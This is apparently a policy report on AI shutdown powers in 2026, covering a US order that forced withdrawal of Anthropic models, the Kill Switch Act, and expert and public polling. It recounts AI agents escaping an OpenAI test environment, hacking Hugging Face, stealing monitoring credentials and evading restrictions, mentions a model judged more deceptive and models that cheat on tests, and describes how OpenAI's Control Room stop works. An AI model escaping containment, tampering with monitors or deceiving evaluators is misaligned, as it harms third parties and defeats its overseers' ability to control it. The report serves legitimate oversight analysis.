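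A third group objects to pre-release review itself, or at least to setting up a system for it. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the June order a mistake because it prepared the way for licensing. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Thirty days is a substantial delay for companies that release new models every few months, though it would be worth accepting to prevent a serious attack on hospitals or banks. The benefit depends on how often a review would find something the developer had missed, and the secret framework has not yet produced any public evidence of such findings.

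The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects on more technical grounds that export controls work only where officials can guard a physical chokepoint. Officials can track a chip by its serial number, it argues, but software has no equivalent. The objection holds for open-weight models but not for hosted ones, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint, as the events of 12 June showed.

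### Fast to impose and slow to challenge

The government can therefore restrict hosted American models very quickly, but not precisely. Officials asked for a ban on foreigners using the models, and the result was a worldwide shutdown that also cut off American hospitals, utilities and companies using them for defence. Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic said could reproduce the same demonstration, stayed available throughout.

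Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check AI users' nationality. Such checks would let a developer obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. But they would require millions of people to prove their citizenship, and officials might issue such orders more readily if American customers were not affected.

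The government had narrower options. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) observes that the United States lacks both a standard way to assess such risks and proportionate responses to them. The eventual settlement combined a better classifier for Fable with limited access to Mythos. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, officials had a reason to escalate, but they could have ordered the company to block the technique by a deadline before ordering it to cut off every foreign user.

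Officials also need a standard of evidence that compares what a model would let attackers do with what they can already do using other models. If Commerce had been required to make that comparison in writing, Anthropic could have answered with test results instead of a press statement. The agencies could keep sensitive details secret and still show the evidence to the developer and a judge.

Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the controls ended seven days later, before the court could rule. An ordinary lawsuit may therefore be too slow to help in a short shutdown and may end before it sets a precedent. A law could instead make emergency orders expire after a fixed period unless officials justified them to a judge. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress, and sees the proposed Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act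 as early attempts at such a framework.

### Customers abroad

After foreign governments and companies lost Fable overnight, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as an example of the danger of relying too heavily on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The research firm Gartner told its clients that the shutdown was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and that it would probably happen again.

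Competitors used the restrictions to promote their own models. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their own future.

If many customers follow that advice, the government will have less control in the next emergency, because it cannot recall an open-weight model. For now, most customers who want the strongest models have to rely on American companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

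## Developers' own shutdowns and the bills that would require them

The June order cut customers off from two finished models. It could not have prevented the attack on another company in July, because the AI agents responsible were running in an OpenAI test that no customer could see. Stopping an AI system can mean any of four actions, which differ in who can take them and what remains afterwards.

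| Action | Who can take it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | The developer, or whoever supplies the chips | The weights saved so far, which the developer can train further later |
| Stop internal use | The developer | The effects of anything the model has already done |
| Withdraw a hosted model | The developer, by choice or under orders | Customers who relied on it |
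| Recall published weights | Nobody | Every downloaded copy |

OpenAI stopped training and internal use several times in 2026. In one case it paused a model before release because the model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

During an internal OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking skills in July 2026, thousands of agents escaped the closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not plan to release.

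The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI could have switched the agents off much sooner if it had understood what they were doing. It opened a security response on 5 July but did not discover the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, when it moved to shut the agents down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff had already noticed one escape and cleaned up the affected system, but that the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing.

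OpenAI has since disclosed dozens of other incidents. In June, for example, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Immediately after the incident, it had halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning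 run was still on hold when it made the announcement, though smaller runs continued.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing. It also abandoned the research model's training run and planned a new one.

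In both cases OpenAI chose when to stop and judged for itself when it was safe to resume. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI also promises in the framework to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level, but it can resume once it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would be adequate (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI writes those standards, so it also controls how long the halt lasts. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity.

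OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Holding back a model means giving up revenue, so this is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can affect its decisions, although waiting is easier when a replacement is only weeks away.

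### The 35-second stop

The September escape also tested rules OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the limit.

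OpenAI has since introduced a central system called *Control Room*, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A monitoring system, itself built on AI models, checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
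3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has flagged the job, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions. The stop does not depend on researchers building an off-switch into their programs. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from frontier research jobs until the system is working again.

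This is a considerable improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September, about two and a half hours passed between the alert and the stop, and in July OpenAI took weeks to understand what was happening. Better detection would therefore save more time than a faster switch. The switch must also be out of the models' reach, since the agents in July obtained credentials for a tool meant to detect intruders.

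OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computation needed to run it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

### Anthropic's more limited response

Anthropic's agents also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Anthropic suspended some evaluations after its July incidents but, unlike OpenAI, did not pause training of its most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic has built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026).

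Anthropic's position is reasonable if its safeguards are as good as it believes, but a developer learns that its containment has failed only when something escapes and someone notices. OpenAI was also confident enough to restart training in August, and another agent escaped within weeks.

Competition also discourages pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public, and either may fall behind the other if it stops alone. If they stop together, they may face antitrust lawsuits. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger one.

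### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders have been much better able to check what escaped agents did than to check whether a company really stopped training. METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July incident, and Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. Transluce said in September that an agent that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th, and reported a similar attempt on a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed either incident by late September, and the department found no evidence that its site was affected.

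The pauses happened inside OpenAI's data centres, and the public evidence for them comes mainly from OpenAI. Its agreements with embedded evaluators date from November, too late for them to observe either pause. In future, evaluators could check job records, and a power meter might show whether the pattern of power use typical of large-scale training had stopped. Either check would help a competitor that would pause only if others did.

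Courts may also order developers to adopt safeguards. By 18 November California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The order the state wants would bind OpenAI in a way that the company's own policies do not.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A federal bill would go further and let officials order a shutdown. Two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It applies to a company that meets three conditions:

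- It operates a "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- It makes that technology available to third parties, for example through an API.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

How much computation a developer can use before reaching the $100 million limit depends on the price of renting chips. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for an H100, $100 million would buy 40 million chip-hours, or about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is well above the EU's threshold and somewhat below California's. If rental prices halved, a developer could use twice as much before the law applied.

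The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down completely. They would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider a graduated system in which a company first slows a model down or disables one ability, and shuts the model off only if the danger is severe. It would also have to consider letting customers switch to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's office (2026) says the bill establishes the graduated system, but the text only requires the department to consider one.

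An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, and notifies users where it can.
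4. The department checks compliance, by inspection if necessary, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
6. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal the minimum annual revenue for a company to be covered. This is a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

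The procedure's main weakness is that an order has no expiry date. The procedure also lets only the company appeal, so a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, could not.

### Whether the Act would have covered the 2026 incidents

The Act defines a covered incident as one of four events: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown system, or loss of control. Loss of control means that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting around safety restrictions. It counts even if it causes no harm, so the Act is much broader than SB 53 on this point.

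But all four events count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face hack began in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that it was exempt. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. That reply is persuasive, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the hack falls under that phrase instead. The bill would probably cover the September escape more easily, because it happened during training, which is not obviously a test.

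It is also unclear whether the Act covers internal models. The agents in July ran mainly on a model that OpenAI did not offer to anyone. If each model must separately meet the conditions on third-party access and revenue, that model falls outside the law. If OpenAI qualifies because of its public products, the law may cover all its large models, including internal ones. On either reading, a company would be exempt if it built a powerful model only for its own use and sold no access to any other model.

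Homeland Security could close the gap for internal models, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology every year. The bill does not require it to update the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would do better to fix the testing exemption itself. A sensible exemption would apply only to misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment.

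Lieu's bill is a poor fit for both events his office says it answers, the Hugging Face hack and the problems with Anthropic's models in June. The published text has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the hack, which may explain the mismatch there. The bill suits the June case even less. Someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused a disaster, so Homeland Security would probably have had no power to act under the bill. Officials might have turned to export law again. Lieu is right that the June order showed the need for defined thresholds and intermediate options, but his bill provides them for a different kind of emergency.

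The bill had not become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the session's final weeks. He had also promised a stricter bill on unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*.

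### Other answers to who holds the switch

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown capability but let companies decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Regular checks are a good idea whoever controls the switch. OpenAI's automatic stop did not work, and the company found out only when it needed the stop.

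In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

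Anthropic had lost two models to an unexplained government order four months earlier, which gives it an obvious interest in a court test but also a fair complaint. The test would protect companies from arbitrary orders much better than an appeal after the fact. It would work badly against agents that are already attacking someone, because the attack may be over before even an urgent hearing is. The "imminent" standard would also be hard to meet for a model that has shown dangerous abilities but not yet used them. A better rule would require prior court approval for long restrictions on a model's release but let officials order a brief emergency stop before they go to court.

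In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in an extreme emergency. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reported in July that the bill was still going through Parliament. Shutting down a data centre would stop every model running there, including open-weight and stolen models that their developers can't control. But it could also cut off hospitals, banks and other customers that rely on the same data centre, and it would not stop models run abroad from serving British users.

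### Copies that no order can reach

None of these proposals can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a company covered by the Kill Switch Act published a model's weights, it could switch off its own hosted service but not other people's copies. It couldn't shut down stolen copies either. The Act requires the company to be able to "shut down such technology", so Homeland Security would have to limit this duty to copies the company runs, or effectively forbid it to publish the weights of its largest models. Off-switches built into chips might eventually work on both published and stolen copies, but nobody has a working prototype.

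TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, supports a shutdown law in principle but told Computer Weekly that criminals could use open or foreign copies that an American order couldn't reach. Even a hosted model may be hard to stop completely. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models run across data centres around the world, in systems designed to keep working when one part fails, and that the developer may not control all of those centres.

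Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. Marlin points out that an agent may already have found weaknesses in a network and set up a way back in. Even if OpenAI had shut the agents down on the first day, Hugging Face would still have had to check its servers and replace its credentials.

Lieu replies in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that closed models are already hacking companies, so Congress should act on those now. This is a strong argument for a limited law, since the models behind the July attack ran on OpenAI's own systems, where a working switch could have stopped them. It is a weaker argument for relying on a switch in the long run, because open-weight models will probably acquire similar abilities.

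### False alarms and misuse

A working shutdown switch could cause serious harm. The withdrawal in June cut off hospitals and utilities for more than two weeks, and dependence on AI services will probably grow. Marlin warns that a false alarm could shut down something critical, and that attackers might steal the switch, fake a shutdown order or demand a ransom. OpenAI's Control Room refuses all requests when the control system fails, which is sensible for research, where a needless stop only causes delay. In a public service, the same design would let anyone who broke the control system cut off every customer.

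The Act's graduated measures partly address this problem. A company could slow a model down, block one dangerous ability, or move hospitals to an earlier version while it investigates. These options need preparation, because the company has to keep the earlier version ready to run and hospitals have to test that their software works with it. If Homeland Security considers such measures without requiring them, a full shutdown may be the only option ready in an emergency.

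Critics also fear that a president could use the power against a disfavoured company. The Next Web notes that the Trump administration, which would hold this power, has been in conflict with Anthropic all year. The Act's requirements for a proportionate response, a report to Congress and court review would make abuse harder than it was under the export rules. But a company could lose its main product for days before a judge considered the case, and officials could allege "concealment of a capability" on thin evidence because the phrase is so vague. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that the US secretary of state had told diplomats to play down foreign fears of an American kill switch, a message that would be harder to believe if the law created one.

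## Surveys of experts and the public

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports that 86% of likely American voters agreed in June 2026 that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". This is good evidence that people want one, but it doesn't show that a switch would work or that Congress will require one. Respondents often give different answers when asked whether a measure is desirable, whether it would work, and whether it will be adopted.

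### Two early expert surveys

In the spring of 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what developers should do, and 51 (55%) replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each respondent rated up to 50 statements. All but one agreed that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", and average agreement across all the statements was 85%.

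The experts were less enthusiastic about involving governments. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), outside audits averaged 1.8, and pausing development after finding dangerous abilities averaged 1.6. Registering large training runs with a government averaged 1.1, and notifying a government before release averaged 0.9. Company staff gave notification an average of 0.5 and academics gave it 1.5, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

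A year later, for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 experts, of whom 76 (25%) replied. Respondents said whether they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. The table shows similar measures from the two surveys.

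| Measure | Developers should do it (2023, average from −2 to 2) | It would reduce risk (2024, lowest and highest agreement across the four risks) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 1.9 | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 1.8 | 62–87% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 1.7 | 70–91% |
| Halting work on a dangerous model | 1.6 | 51–78%, if a third party sets the danger threshold |

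An expert can think that developers should commission audits and still doubt that audits would do much to protect elections, so the second survey does not show that experts lost faith in audits after 2023.

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions made it possible to compare the measures on their merits, but left out most of what makes governance difficult. For example, the experts rated a version of incident reporting that includes near misses, whereas California's law did not even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack.

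The high feasibility ratings should also be read with caution. Experts could mark a measure as "not feasible" if they thought the science was not ready, and 97% accepted that halting work when a model crosses a danger threshold was feasible. But a company can follow such a rule only if someone can measure the danger, which has since become harder because models can cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Neither survey asked about government licences for new models or checks built into chips.

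### Who answers expert surveys

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and that people who cared more about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Their list of invitees also leaned towards specialists in AI safety and governance, who might be expected to support safety measures. In the 2024 survey, people from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. These six respondents were too few to represent the companies that would have to carry out the measures.

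The response rate matters because experts who didn't reply may have disagreed. In the worst case, where all of them did, 50 of the 92 experts invited to the 2023 survey, or 54%, would still have supported outside audits. In the 2024 survey, the highest agreement for any measure was 91% of respondents, or about 69 people, which would be only 23% of those invited. The real figure is surely much higher, but the survey cannot show how much. Neither calculation corrects for experts whom the researchers never invited.

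### What experts expect governments to do

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in European AI policy both what they wanted and what they expected. They ran a Policy Delphi in mid-2024, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements among experts. They invited 203 specialists, and 29 (14%) took part in at least one of the two rounds.

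One survey statement was that treaties or international bodies would establish "robust instruments of global AI governance" by the end of the decade. Of those who answered, 86% called this desirable, but only six people, about 28%, thought it likely. Nearly half wanted governments to severely restrict larger and more capable models in the next few years because of safety concerns, but 82% thought this unlikely or were neutral. Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a desirability-probability gap.

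To make European rules last, these experts put the most weight on resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which 84% rated as important, compared with 61% for a legal definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies. Most (80%) also rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Respondents to the 2024 survey had to assume competent enforcement, which these experts thought was what Europe most needed to provide.

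The most recent expert evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts for numerical forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers collected between 19 May and 10 June. Participants forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 50% by 2030.

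People who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos and the EU powers about to take effect. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not count towards the forecast because both models were already out. The White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 came before its release, and the Forecasting Research Institute said it would monitor whether the case met its criteria. If an informal request counts, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance by 2028 to something that happened within about two weeks. If only a formal order counts, the forecast is still open. Either way,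 the events of June weaken the argument that voluntary restraint would keep governments from acting.

The same panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough 31% chance by 2035, well below the 75% chance of a restricted release by 2034. The experts therefore seem to expect governments to restrict a release before a disaster of that size.

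It is unclear whether expert opinion has changed since 2023, because these studies used different questions and respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (being drawn towards a number seen earlier) among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that asking the same panel repeatedly can help separate real changes of opinion from noise. Asking the panel the question about restricted releases again could show whether the events of June changed anyone's forecast.

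### What Americans want

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

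The first result is solid, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found nearly the same thing in February. In Pew's survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it too slow, and 16% were not sure. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer, and 27% said the pace was about right. Some of that 27% may have chosen the middle answer because they had no firm view.

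But neither of these questions asks how to control AI. Three polls from May and June 2026 asked about specific mechanisms:

- The off-switch poll questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Its respondents came from online panels that anyone can join. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions.
- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers 1,690 adults questioned on 18 and 19 June, a week after Anthropic withdrew its models.
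- ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) covers 750 Republican voters questioned in May for an advocacy group.

The table shows which questions included an argument against the measure.

| Measure | Argument against it? | Support | Oppose | Unsure | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety-test results | No | 89% | 11% | – | Verasight |
| Independent review before release | No | 89% | 11% | – | Verasight |
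| A guaranteed off switch | No | 86% | 6% | 9% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government power to delay a release that experts have found dangerous | No | 81% | 8% | 10% | ARI, Republicans only |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Yes | 69% | 14% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| Formal safety review before release | Yes | 65% | 19% | 15% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government tests for national-security risks | Yes | 59% | 23% | 18% | AI Policy Institute |
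| Shared international safety standards | Yes | 55% | 26% | 19% | AI Policy Institute |

Every measure has majority support, but support is much lower where the question included an objection. The measures also differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap. When asked to choose between required and voluntary government review of new models, 65% of voters chose required review and 22% chose voluntary. President Trump had signed an order making review voluntary eight days before that poll began.

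### How firm public opinion is

People can give a confident answer about a measure they have never thought about. The off-switch question did not specify who would control the switch, what would trigger it, or which services would stop. The interviews also ended the day before the government's order led Anthropic to cut off all Fable users, including hospitals. The question therefore measured support for a general principle, and a particular shutdown might not get a similar majority.

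ARI asked about a system that national security experts had already "determined" to be a serious threat. In the Fable case, the government and the company disagreed about whether the system was a serious threat. Respondents were much less confident when Verasight asked about a real dispute. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government, and 14% chose Anthropic.

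The alternatives a poll offers matter as much as its wording. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, 63% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. Most voters would apparently prefer something less drastic than a ban, though a campaigner could cite the first result as proof that most want one.

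Still, support for testing and audits persists when people hear the objections. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), a University of Maryland team gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side. Most found the arguments against regulation convincing, yet 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use, and 78% wanted the government to be able to audit them afterwards. The figures in 2024 were 81% and 77%.

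This is some of the best evidence that public support can persist after people hear an opposing argument, although the response rate was only 7.9%. The questions concerned programs that make decisions about matters such as hiring and healthcare, so support for frontier-model testing might be different. Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

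Answers about international agreements vary more. In ARI's poll, 77% of Republicans supported President Trump negotiating an agreement with China. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 49% of Republicans supported shared safety standards with other countries, after reading that such agreements could constrain American companies while China continued without restrictions. The proposals were different, but naming the president probably raised support for the first, and the warning about China probably lowered support for the second.

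### Britain and Australia

British support for shutdown powers is about as high. NatCen, a research institute, surveyed 3,513 people in November 2024 through a probability-based panel. DIGIT reports that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports later British figures showing 82% support for mandatory safety testing.

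The Minderoo Foundation, a charity that campaigns for safer AI, surveyed Australians in January 2026. Its *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that when people had to choose between strict and minimal rules, 69% chose strict ones. But when the survey offered a balance between safety and innovation, that was the most popular choice. Only 9% had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute, so most could not have been judging how well Australia's existing arrangements work.

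### Wanting rules without trusting the regulators

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, found general support for regulation but often low to middling trust in companies or governments to carry it out. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. Verasight found that 43% thought the rules AI companies proposed for themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

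People can want a measure without expecting it to work. American Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer required review of new models, by 70% to 62%. But Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that they were also more likely to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. That difference may partly reflect who was in power, and a new administration could reverse it.

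Broad support also puts less pressure on legislators than one might expect from the percentages. None of these questions covered whether people would change their vote over AI, and the companies that would have to comply have strong reasons to lobby. Low trust also makes secrecy a problem, because a government that reviews models under unpublished rules relies on confidence that many voters do not have, even if they support the review itself.
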